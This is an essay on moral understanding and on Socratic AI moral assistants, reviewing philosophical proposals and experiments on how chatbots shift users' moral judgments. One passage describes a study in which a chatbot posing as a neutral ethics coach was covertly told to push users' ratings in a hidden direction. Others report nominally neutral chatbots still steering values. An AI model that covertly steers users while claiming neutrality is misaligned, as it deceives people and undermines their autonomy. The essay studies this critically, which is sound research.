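If Ruth explains that the wrong does not depend on Tom's finding out, she may only be repeating the questions. If she says that Tom could have burned the diaries himself, and did not because he had her word, she has added something the questioner never mentioned, which is good evidence that she was thinking about the promise. But if she is like Julie, she may not give this evidence, and may say only "I promised him" and burn the diaries unopened.

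The opposite error is to take a good explanation as proof of moral understanding. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a hedge fund manager who can explain perfectly why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price beyond what patients can pay, but who sees this as no reason against doing it and goes ahead. Dishaw distinguishes him from a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price, then gives in to temptation. Likewise, if Ruth reads the diaries and feels ashamed, she may still have understood the promise well. But if she explains why it binds and then sees no reason not to read them, her explanation has left out something important.

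Suppose, as a new case, that Ruth had also promised to water Tom's garden until he came home from hospital, but he died there. If she has only learned that promises to the dead are binding, she will think she has to go on watering. If she has understood that in the original case Tom relied on her for something he wanted done after his death, she can see that this promise has lapsed, because he wanted the garden watered for his return.

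A new problem also separated the pupils who had understood the geometry lesson from those who had only followed it. But whoever marks Ruth's answer about the garden has to rely on his own view of promises, and if that view is wrong, he may fail her for a good answer. She could also apply a false principle perfectly, just as the man with the feud can work out exactly whom he must attack if someone injures his cousin.

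Suppose someone tells Ruth that Tom no longer exists, so there is nobody left for her to wrong. This objection targets the weak point in the questioner's argument. Ruth might reply that she gave her word to Tom while he was alive, and that he wanted it because he would not be there to see to the diaries. His death makes the promise fall due, so it would be strange if his death also cancelled it. This answer may not settle the matter, but she could hardly give it without seeing which part of the argument the objection challenges.

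This test is the one most likely to reward cleverness. A skilled debater could defend the promise without caring whether it binds, while Adeimantus's listeners might be right but unable to answer the objection. It would be fairer to let Ruth think about the objection for a few days and talk it over with friends. If she still has no answer, it would be worth asking how sure she is that Tom relied on her, since she may have better reason to believe that than to accept the objection.

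**Another questioner.** A month later Ruth's sister, who thinks the promise ended with Tom, asks her about it in a different way. If Ruth agrees with her sister as readily as she agreed with the first questioner, her belief was never tied down. Ruth's answers will be more informative if her questioners hold different views.

However, Ruth may hold firm because she has told everyone what she thinks and does not want to look foolish, or because someone she trusts agrees with her. Such agreement is not always a bad sign, since *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that an expert's support can protect a person's understanding by removing doubts that would have misled her. But it does make her steadiness harder to interpret. Sometimes she ought to change her mind. If her sister reveals that Tom had later asked a cousin to keep the diaries safe, a Ruth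 who understood why the promise mattered would reconsider. Changing her view counts in her favour if she does it because of new reasons rather than new wording.

**The opposite conclusion.** In the *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that a trained speaker can be more convincing than a doctor about health, at least to people who know nothing about it (459a–c). The speaker needs only a technique of persuasion, and such a technique works as well for false claims as for true ones. So it is worth asking whether a questioner could have led Ruth just as easily to the view that she is free to read the diaries:

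- Nobody can owe anything to a person who does not exist.
- Tom no longer exists.
- So Ruth no longer owes Tom anything, and the promise does not bind her.

Socrates, who tells Meno that the soul is immortal, might reject the second statement, but many people would accept all three. If Ruth would also have said "yes" to these, we learn little about promises from her assent to the first set. She cannot easily find out whether she would have, because the first conversation has already influenced her. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different people different conversations, as some have done in experiments on moral judgments. Ruth can more simply compare the two arguments. One relies on the assumption that death changes only what Tom can find out, and the other on the assumption that a debt cannot outlast the person it is owed to. If she can say which assumption she rejects and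 why, she has done more than agree with either questioner.

The fifth test can mislead in both directions. A skilful questioner may be able to argue people out of a true belief they hold for good reasons, as a good barrister can make an honest witness doubt what she saw. And if no questioner could persuade Ruth of the opposite view, that may be because she grew up in a family where nobody would consider breaking a promise to the dead.

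Someone who does badly on most of these tests probably went along with the questions, unless she is like Julie. Someone who does well has probably made the view her own, but it could still be false. Dishaw points out that nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it. Similarly, if promises to the dead do not bind, Ruth cannot understand why hers does, however well she explains it. She may understand an argument and see correctly that its conclusion follows from its premises, even though one of them is false. She may also have understood part of the matter, like Anna in another of Dishaw's examples. Anna, a journalist deciding whether to tell her family that she is going somewhere dangerous, gives weight both to the wrong of lying and to the worry that the truth would cause, but reaches the wrong decision. Ruth could likewise be right that Tom's reliance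 on her matters, but wrong that it still binds her.

Ruth's sister could pass the same five tests. She might explain in her own words that a promise gives another person a claim, which he can enforce or give up, and that a dead man can do neither. She could apply this to the garden, answer the point about Tom's reliance by saying that he got the peace of mind he wanted while he was alive, and hold her view against every questioner. At least one of the sisters would then be wrong about the diaries despite having passed every test.

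## Should an AI that helps people with moral questions ask instead of answer?

People already take moral questions to chatbots, and the chatbots answer them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes cases where the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and much else. The users often agreed and adopted the AI's standards without working anything out for themselves. Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine* ("maieutic" means "relating to midwifery"), says these conversations are lopsided because the person always asks and the AI always answers. Socrates asked the questions himself, and several philosophers have proposed that AI should do the same.

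### Machines that decide and machines that advise

Much of the later work starts from the proposal in Lara and Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019). Moral enhancement is the use of technology to make people morally better. Some philosophers had suggested doing this with substances such as the hormone oxytocin. Lara and Deckers prefer AI because it need not interfere with anyone's biology, but they reject two ways of using it.

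In what they call exhaustive enhancement, a machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out, either because a brain implant directs them or because they face penalties if they don't. Lara and Deckers have five objections:

1. People disagree about which moral theory to build in.
2. Programmers make mistakes, and hardware fails.
3. A computer cannot make moral judgements, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity they require.
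4. The machine would freeze morality as it stood. One built in the nineteenth century might have approved of slavery.
5. People who only obey would lose their skill in moral reasoning, and with it the point of being moral.

The third objection is the weakest. Lara and Deckers imagine a man who is about to boil some unfamiliar shellfish when the animals speak to him. They say he might be moved to spare them, while a computer would go on treating them as mussels. A current language model would surely detect that the animals were talking, though that doesn't settle whether it would be *moved*. The fifth objection applies even if the machine is always right, because people who obeyed it would not understand why it was right.

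The second approach is an adviser that works from the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start with someone who cares about the environment but does not know which bin her paper cup belongs in. Their software would have the answer. It might ask her questions, but only to find out her values, and it would then tell her what a person with those values ought to do. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. Experts would also install basic filters to stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal.

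Lara and Deckers object that the user need not understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the software broke down she would judge no better than before. Nothing encourages her to question the values themselves, either. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this by saying that the advice will sometimes surprise her. If she has told the software that she wants to do as much good as possible, it may tell her to give away half her income. She might then decide to give a third, or conclude that she does not hold that view after all. So answers can also make people think, but only when the user dislikes them, because someone who hears what she hoped to hear has no reason to think further.

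### The Socratic assistant

In Lara and Deckers's own design, the user proposes a solution, the assistant questions it, and the user decides, so she has "the first and the final word". They want her to reach a judgement that has stood up to scrutiny of its facts, logic and ethics. They do not share the theory of recollection's assumption that the right answer is already inside her.

Take an invented example. Nadia's father has dementia, and every evening he asks when his wife is coming home. She died two years ago. Nadia tells him "tomorrow", and wonders whether this is wrong. Lara and Deckers give the assistant six functions, which might help her as follows:

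1. **Empirical support:** Nadia assumes that the truth would upset her father as much as it did the first time. The assistant asks how she knows, and finds her the relevant research.
2. **Conceptual clarity:** It asks whether she would count changing the subject as a lie.
3. **Logic:** It looks for fallacies and contradictions in what she says.
4. **Ethical plausibility:** It tells her what the main ethical theories imply, and warns her if her view is far from common sense.
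5. **Personal limitations:** Using sensors that monitor her sleep, meals and surroundings, it warns her when she is too tired to decide well.
6. **Carrying out the decision:** Once she has decided, it suggests how to put her decision into practice.

The third function is closest to the elenchus. In another invented exchange, Nadia says it is all right to lie to someone you love if the truth would make them miserable. The assistant asks whether, if Nadia had an incurable illness, her sister, who loves her, could hide it from her. Nadia says certainly not. The assistant points out that this news would make her miserable, so her two answers conflict. Nadia replies that she could act on the news, for example by putting her affairs in order, but her father can do nothing with his. She now says such lies are all right only when the person can make no use of the truth.

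If Nadia is right about her sister, she has found that her first principle was too broad. She could instead have decided that her sister is allowed to lie to her. The assistant also hasn't shown that the narrower principle is true. Another questioner might ask whether people are entitled to the truth only when it is useful to them.

Lara and Deckers also list questions the assistant might ask. Some are open, such as "Why?" Others are statements phrased as questions, such as "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" If the assertion has no basis, the assistant ought to tell the user, and doing so with a question does no harm. But such questions mean the Socratic assistant also gives answers. It differs from the adviser mainly in leaving the moral verdict to the user.

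### Autonomy and neutrality

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends the design by appealing to autonomy. Some critics fear that moral enhancement would remove people's freedom to do wrong. Lara thinks this worry is misplaced, because a woman too decent to consider stealing is no less free than a thief. On Lara's account, a person is autonomous if she acts on values she has reflected on and made her own, and has the self-control to follow them. A drug that makes her kinder bypasses her reflection. An adviser that works from her stated values does little better, because the software does all the reasoning once she has entered them.

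Lara calls the improved assistant SocrAI. It would train people to reason and would hold no moral doctrine of its own. Lara models it on Socrates as the midwife in the *Theaetetus*, rather than the Socrates of the *Meno*, who professes ignorance while relying on a doctrine. Users would then have less reason to fear that the assistant was secretly leading them to a particular conclusion. As further protection, SocrAI would have no human or animal form and would not imitate emotions. Users could also pause at any time to ask where its information came from.

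One objection is that an assistant without moral values would only make people better at arguing, as the sophists did. Lara replies that anyone who has to be consistent, use clear concepts and get the facts right must give up many views. Several incompatible views would remain, which Lara welcomes. The reply holds for prejudices that rest on factual mistakes, but SocrAI might only help the man with the family feud explain his principle of revenge better.

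SocrAI is also less neutral than Lara suggests. Lara wants it to use virtual reality to show users how other people think and feel, and says that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. Many people would accept this standard, but the man with the feud would not, since he thinks his own family matters more. SocrAI would be taking sides if it held him to it.

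SocrAI would learn from experience how to get better arguments out of people. Lara sees no problem if it learned to keep quiet about a user's inaccuracies and follow the user's argument to the end, much as Socrates does with the slave's first mistake. But SocrAI would then know where the conversation was heading and not tell the user, which also fits badly with Lara's concern for openness.

### Pointing and arguing

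Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also favour a Socratic design, because it can inspire people without acting as an authority. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to take his word for it, but if he points to the window, she can look for herself. An assistant that directs people's attention in this way does not need to be an expert. In another of their examples, Sonja finds a real mistake in her statistics because Rahij made a joke about them. So an AI could in principle help someone to see a moral truth that the AI itself did not know.

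Landes and colleagues add that inspiration doesn't depend on grammar. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can deliver a verdict, while a plain statement, such as that steak is the right choice because it will give you the most pleasure, can make someone examine her reasons. The effect depends on whether she treats the AI's words as something to think about. This seems right, so replacing answers with questions is not enough. It also demands a lot of users, who must take the assistant seriously enough to make an effort but not so seriously that they obey it. Most people expect software to save them effort.

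The window comparison makes moral questions look easier than they are. Anyone who looks out will see the same rain, but Nadia cannot check her principle about lying in this way.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think SocrAI leaves out an important part of Socrates, who had philosophical views of his own and was "not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition, such as virtual versions of Socrates, Confucius and the Stoic Epictetus. These would argue with the user and with one another. Volkman and Gabriels would judge the results by how clearly, cogently and sensitively the user takes part in the discussion, as they judge philosophy students. They admit that their system would make moral questions harder and might leave people in aporia.

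Later work has tried related designs. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* builds an adviser from several language-model agents and bases it on reflective equilibrium. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared personas for a moral assistant. The Socratic persona scored well but unevenly, and the study recommends a "virtue exemplar" as the default because it scored more evenly across qualities such as emotional care and support for autonomy. A persona could have all of these qualities and still lead people to false conclusions.

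### With an answer in view, or without one

If Nadia's assistant has already concluded that she should stop lying to her father, it is like Socrates in the geometry lesson. It can choose examples that suit its conclusion and move on quickly when she finds a difference between them. If she ends up agreeing, it may be because of how the assistant led her. An assistant that has no view and only looks for conflicts among her answers is like Socrates with Charmides. It can show her that two answers conflict, but not which one to give up.

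Volkman and Gabriels describe a related dilemma for advisers. An adviser that works only from the user's values can do little to improve her. If it promotes other values, a user who does not share them must either obey it or ignore it. The Socratic assistant was meant to avoid this dilemma by giving no advice, but it still has to choose its questions, either with an answer in mind or without one.

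Leading questions do little harm when the user can check the answer herself. Socrates led the slave to the diagonal, but the slave could count the half-squares. In the same way, an assistant that knows Nadia is wrong about dementia can lead her to the evidence, and she can read it. Leading her to a moral premise is more troubling because she has no similar way to check it. The assistant would also need good grounds for the premise. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that people who hope for moral enhancement through AI often assume that moral expertise exists and that machines could have it, and that this assumption still needs examining.

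An assistant without an answer can compare Nadia's existing beliefs and also bring in facts and cases that are new to her, as it did with her sister's lie, and these may improve her principle. But probably no language model is completely without a view. Training may have unintentionally made the assistant favour some answers, and its choice of cases may reflect that.

### Possible ways out

One remedy is for the assistant to declare its aim, so that Nadia can listen to its questions as a juror listens to a barrister. A declaration of neutrality is much less useful, because she cannot tell from the questions whether it is true. For the experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also to use questions and comparisons to push people's ratings of an immoral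 act in a set direction, without revealing that direction. Someone independent would have to inspect an assistant's instructions to rule this out. Even an honest declaration leaves out any bias that nobody has noticed, and it does not tell Nadia which question is misleading. Still, if she asks the assistant what it thinks and it has a view, it should tell her instead of asking another question.

Nadia could also have two assistants argue opposite sides, which might show her that their disagreement comes down to one premise, such as whether her father's wishes from before his illness still count. However, two opponents can share a mistake. Two Athenians could have argued about how a master should punish his slave without asking whether anyone should own slaves. Two assistants that run on the same language model might have the same blind spots, even if one plays a Stoic and the other a Confucian.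 *Can Artificial Intelligence be Socratic?* (2026) suggests that an AI could apply the Socratic method to its own workings. This might reveal that its answers conflict, but not which of them it should give up.

The freedom to retract an answer is more promising with software than it was with Socrates, because an assistant could help Nadia work out which answer to take back. It could list everything she has accepted and show her which conclusions depend on each item. She could withdraw the one she trusts least and see what changes. Lara and Deckers suggest something similar, which is to set out a user's argument formally to show where it fails. The list would help whether or not the assistant had an aim of its own, though Nadia would still have to decide what to withdraw.

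Finally, Nadia could choose the questions. She might ask for the strongest objection to her view, or how a nurse would see it. This gives the assistant less influence over the conversation, but she may avoid uncomfortable questions. She also cannot ask about something that has never occurred to her, which is a small version of Meno's paradox. A sensible compromise would be to let her ask first and then have the assistant list what she has not asked about.

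### Judging the steps

All of these remedies work only if users can judge the steps of an argument even when they cannot judge its conclusion. They often can in arithmetic, where they can check, for example, that 83 divides 8,051.

A moral argument usually contains facts, inferences and at least one moral premise. Nadia can look up the facts and, with some help, check the inferences. But the premise that people may lie to someone who can't use the truth is at least as hard to judge as the lie she tells her father every evening. She may well be surer that telling him the truth would be cruel than of any principle about lying. If so, she can reasonably use the conclusion to judge the premise, much as someone who has apparently proved that 1 equals 2 knows that a step in the proof is wrong.

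People may also change their minds without judging the steps at all. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Someone who has to answer questions may pay closer attention than someone who receives advice. But Lara and Deckers expect people to find an AI's arguments more persuasive than a human's because they trust machines to be reliable. They count this as an advantage, but it looks more like a danger, since if Nadia gives up her view because a machine questioned it, she has still taken its word. In *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, Lara and del Valle (2026) extend the Socratic model to systems that recommend films or products, which would ask users what they would like to want. They cite the philosopher Michał Klincewicz's earlier warning that an AI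 may persuade people partly because they trust automated technology too much, and they accept that such worries remain pressing.

### Does the choice of questions already steer?

Even if Nadia judges every step correctly, she may miss something that none of the steps mentions. Suppose one assistant asks how her father reacts when he hears that his wife is dead, and another asks what he would have wanted back when he was well, had he known this would happen. Both questions are fair, and she can answer both honestly. The first is likely to make the lie look kind, while the second may make it look disrespectful if he hated being deceived. If Nadia hears only one, she could reason perfectly and still reach the conclusion the questioner wanted.

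*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that AI should help people inquire for themselves instead of nudging them, which means influencing their choices without removing any options. Koralus cites evidence that people choose differently between the same options when asked which to reject instead of which to accept. But he warns against exaggerating such effects, because researchers have found it hard to produce them reliably, and for many choices a large number of equivalent wordings give roughly the same result. He also disputes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus compares this to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, although many old cities grew without a planner.

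This is a good reply to anyone who uses inevitability to excuse deliberate steering. It is less reassuring about Nadia's two questions, because they raise different relevant facts rather than just wording the same question differently. No assistant can ask about everything, so any selection of questions will favour some considerations over others, whether or not anyone planned it.

Steering of this kind is not always bad. If a question makes Nadia think for the first time about what her father would have wanted, she is better placed to decide, even if the questioner hoped it would change her mind. The questioner does wrong when it leaves out something it has reason to think would matter to her. By that standard, an assistant that knew of both questions and asked only the one that suited its conclusion would mislead her, even if everything it said was true.

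## What happens to people's moral judgments after a guided conversation?

Experiments can partly answer whether an assistant's questions would steer someone like Nadia, and researchers have begun to run them. They ask people to judge moral cases, have them talk with a person or a chatbot, and see whether their judgments change. The results depend a good deal on whether the questioner is trying to lead people toward a particular view.

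### Being asked for reasons by a person

In 1958 the philosopher Benson Mates complained that colleagues who appealed to ordinary language relied too much on people's first answers. He suggested a "Socratic questionnaire", which would press people with borderline cases, counterexamples and the awkward consequences of what they had said. Hansen, Francis and Greening (2024), in *Socratic Questionnaires*, tried a version of this in three experiments. In the first, a research assistant held one-on-one typed conversations with 40 people, averaging about 48 minutes each. Another 41 people answered the same questions in an ordinary online survey.

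One pair of questions posed a moral dilemma in which a nuclear power plant is about to melt down and kill everyone in a nearby town. In one version, the participant can prevent this by inserting material that will kill an employee, and in the other by pushing a foreman into the cooling circuits. The assistant took each participant's answer, asked for their reasons, then said some people disagreed and asked how the participant would respond.

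In both formats, more people were willing to sacrifice the employee than to push the foreman. The conversation had no detectable effect on either judgment, and participants revised only two of their answers about the power plant. They also answered questions about whether a white plaster wall is brown if someone has painted it brown, and about how long a game-show contestant must think before she knows an answer. The two formats at first gave somewhat different results on these questions, but the differences had disappeared by the third experiment, in which both groups received the same pay and task description.

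This does not show that Socratic questioning has no effect on moral judgments, because the assistant never drew a contradiction from anyone's answers, and "some people disagree" is a weak objection. With about 40 people in each format, the first experiment could also have missed a modest effect. It is still a useful comparison, because it suggests that few people change their minds about a case like this just because someone asks for their reasons and mentions the other side.

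The transcripts reveal more than the totals. One woman who would have sacrificed a life in both versions explained that she had imagined the foreman as "a bad person", which made it easier. The scenario doesn't describe his character, so her answer was partly about a different case. A survey would have recorded only that she was willing to push him. Hansen and colleagues argue that the main benefit of such conversations is that asking for reasons can show what someone is agreeing to, even if she does not change her answer, and they seem to be right.

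### Chatbots with a target

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. They rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, they discussed the act with an "ethics coach", a chatbot that asked directive questions. For the other four, they chatted with a different bot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

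If someone's first rating was above 5, the coach tried to lower it by raising things like the pressure the wrongdoer was under, or whether the harm could be undone. If it was below 5, the coach tried to raise it by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. If it was exactly 5, the coach chose a direction at random. The coach ended each turn with a question. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more. Their average ratings were:

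| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has only 26 people because the other 21 never gave a discussed act a rating below 5.

The main difficulty is that the coach almost always pushed towards the middle of the scale. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, and someone who gives an unusually high rating today will probably give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look just like persuasion here.

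The researchers checked for regression by separating the acts in the unrelated chats into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes of chat, so regression probably does not explain the immediate change. The result after two weeks is less clear. By then, participants had significantly lowered their high ratings of acts they had never discussed, while the ratings that the coach had lowered had barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the coach's effect lasted. But the gap between the discussed and undiscussed acts had also narrowed, as it would if the coach had only hastened a change that was going to happen anyway.

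Regression to the mean alone could still make the coach look persuasive on the researchers' overall index of persuasion. For acts that people discussed with the coach, the index usually counts movement towards the middle as success, whether the rating rose or fell. For the other acts, rises and falls cancel out.

The immediate change may also have a simpler explanation. Talking about the judge and his friend for five minutes, with anyone, might make an extreme rating seem too extreme. The comparison group spent those minutes on cats and dogs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the coach's steering from the effect of thinking about the act for longer.

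The researchers describe the result as a change in "core moral values", which seems too strong. They chose these acts because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, and participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently. The researchers also infer that participants did not notice the coach's influence, because participants found it as likable and convincing as the other bot. That may be true, but people can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it.

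A better design is to assign the direction of the conversation at random. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with two versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They instructed one to reason from moral rules (a *deontological* view) and the other from what produces the most well-being (a *utilitarian* view). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned version and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

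In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm overall. In the other ten, a similar act does not do enough good to be worth it. Someone who cares only about outcomes will accept the harm in the first ten and reject it in the second ten, while someone with a strict rule against harm will reject it in all 20. The method that Lyu and colleagues used, called process dissociation, turns each person's answers into two scores:

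- *U* (utilitarian) = the share of harmful acts she rejects when the harm is not worth it, minus the share she rejects when it is.
- *D* (deontological) = the share she rejects when the harm is worth it, divided by (1 − *U*).

For example, if a woman rejects nine of the ten acts that are not worth it and five of the ten that are worth it, her *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

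The two groups started with nearly the same scores. After the conversations, *D* was higher among people who had talked with the deontological version, and *U* was higher among those who had talked with the utilitarian version. Each group's other score stayed about the same. Two weeks later the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on *D* and 0.73 on *U*. Psychologists usually count a difference of 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The gain in *D* had partly faded by then, but the gain in *U* had not faded significantly.

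This is much stronger evidence of steering than the ratings from Hong Kong. Both groups discussed the same dilemmas, so neither regression to the mean nor extra time to think can explain why they moved apart. When a harmful act does more good than harm, people with a higher *D* reject it more often, and people with a higher *U* reject it less often. So people's verdicts depended partly on which chatbot they happened to get. If such a dilemma has a right answer, two people who reach opposite verdicts cannot both have recognized that answer.

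Lyu and colleagues think the effect lasted because people had internalized the arguments rather than just going along with them. This is possible, but the last round used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier decisions and repeated them. The chatbots presented a moral outlook instead of drawing conclusions from people's own answers, and participants averaged only about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, which leaves little time for an elenchus.

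A second experiment tested whether the change carried over to new questions. 274 Americans talked with one of the two versions or judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, and then everyone gave an opinion on 11 policies that the chatbots had not been set to discuss. Talking with the utilitarian version raised *U*, but this had no detectable effect on people's views of the policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological version, by raising *D*, made people less willing to vote for all 11. These estimates cover only the part of the effect that runs through *D*, not the overall difference in support between the groups.

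This looks like a rather crude kind of transfer. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. A rule against harming people gives a clear reason to oppose torture, but much less reason to oppose a ban on guns. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought deontological thinking would make people wary of endorsing any change that might involve them in wrongdoing. If they were right, participants had acquired a general reluctance to approve new policies, which is different from understanding why a particular act is wrong.

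### Did the reasons matter?

People who change their minds after hearing an argument may have done so for some other reason. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* tested this with the trolley case in which saving five people means pushing a man off a bridge. Before giving their own judgments, 1,269 people read short advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

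When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70% of the people it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Including an argument made no statistically significant difference. The moral advisor influenced people about as much as ChatGPT did.

Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor, even though they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. The researchers suggest that people accepted the advice because it relieved them of a hard choice, and then looked for a way to justify accepting it. In their view, those who could not appeal to the advisor's authority told themselves that the advice made sense.

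One could object that the result does not show that reasons make no difference. The argument for pushing the man, that five lives are worth more than one, is so familiar that participants who read only the recommendation could easily have supplied it themselves. The advice was also just a few sentences that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022, and participants could not reply to it. An argument that was new to them, or drawn from their own answers, might well have had more effect.

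Still, the result makes it harder to interpret someone's explanation of her view. If Ruth's sister asks why she now thinks the promise to Tom binds her, Ruth may give a good reason that she thought of only after she had agreed. Her explanation is therefore poor evidence of how she came to hold the view. She may still understand the reason, since people can come to understand a view after they have accepted it.

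### Chatbots without a target

Directive chatbots can lead people to different conclusions, so a natural alternative is a chatbot that doesn't steer them toward a particular one, as Lara proposed with SocrAI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation.

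For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbot's instructions were to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend a choice or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. After each dilemma, everyone wrote their advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

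All three chatbots moved people towards personal values, although they recommended nothing. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, relative to people who read the summary (*d* = 0.37–0.51). People mostly gave more weight to ambition and similar values, and did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had disappeared.

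Even a change that lasts only a few minutes may matter because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, people often make a decision during the conversation or soon after it. However, they did not record which choice each participant recommended, so the shift may not have affected anyone's advice. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thought could explain some of the effect.

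Rahman and colleagues suspect that all three chatbots pushed in the same direction because the models share a bias towards the values of Western, individualistic societies. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The shift was not necessarily a distortion, because someone advising the 18-year-old might at first have given too little weight to what he wanted for himself.

The study shows that telling a chatbot to be neutral does not guarantee a neutral effect. It is not quite a test of SocrAI, though, because every conversation began with a preset message asking what was worth weighing. The chatbot therefore listed considerations before participants had said anything of their own.

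Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that comes closer to the Socratic model. It follows the tradition of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, whose followers help people examine their own experience rather than cross-examine them. The chatbot was instructed to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was told not to persuade, praise or criticize, and to ask a question only if the answer would deepen the person's thinking.

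The study involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot. Others spent the same time writing answers to similar questions alone, or watched an unrelated video. Li and colleagues scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their views and whether they treated counterarguments with respect.

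Groups that had talked with the chatbot had better discussions than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) or reflected alone (*d* = 0.27). The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Reflecting alone made people less confident that they understood how the policy would work, which resembles a mild form of aporia, but it did not improve their discussions.

The language model that talked with the participants also scored the discussions. Rahman and colleagues found that people's advice echoed the words and ideas of their own chatbot. If this happened here too, the model might have given high scores to arguments that sounded like its own. Li and colleagues compared a sample of its scores with human judgments and found good agreement, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

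The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30% of those who talked with it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who reflected alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three groups had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The equal amount of change is weak evidence of this, since two groups can move equally far towards opposite views. The shared direction of change is better evidence, though the group discussion may have hidden some earlier steering. Li and colleagues also warn that a carefully neutral chatbot could still push people unintentionally. Moreover, the questions were about policy, and people can change their minds about a policy by learning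 how a programme works, without changing any moral view.

### Which of the five tests have researchers used?

None of these studies used all five of the tests that could show whether Ruth had recognized something or only gone along.

| Study | Reason in own words | New case | Objection | Another questioner later | Opposite target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Yes | No | A mild one | No | No |
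| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Not scored | No | Not scored | Delay only | Yes, but not at random |
| Lyu and colleagues | No | Eleven policies | No | Delay only | Yes, at random |
| *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* | No | No | No | No | Yes, at random |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scored only for resemblance to the chatbot | Values only | No | No | No |
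| Li and colleagues | Yes, in discussion | No | From the group | The group, soon after | No |

Some experiments steered people at random towards opposite views, and other studies examined people's reasons, but no study that steered people also examined their reasons or raised objections. So nobody yet knows whether people whom a chatbot has led to opposite conclusions can explain and defend them equally well. The set of 11 policies is the closest moral equivalent so far to the new problems in Goldin's classroom.

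### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would combine these tests. Suppose researchers describe Ruth's promise to burn Tom's diaries unread, and ask people whether it still binds her after his death and how sure they are. They then assign each person at random, whatever her first answer, to one of five conditions:

1. A directive questioner leads her towards the view that the promise binds.
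2. A directive questioner leads her towards the view that it does not.
3. A non-directive questioner asks for her reasons and what might count against them.
4. She reads one of the two arguments as a plain statement, without questions.
5. She talks about something unrelated.

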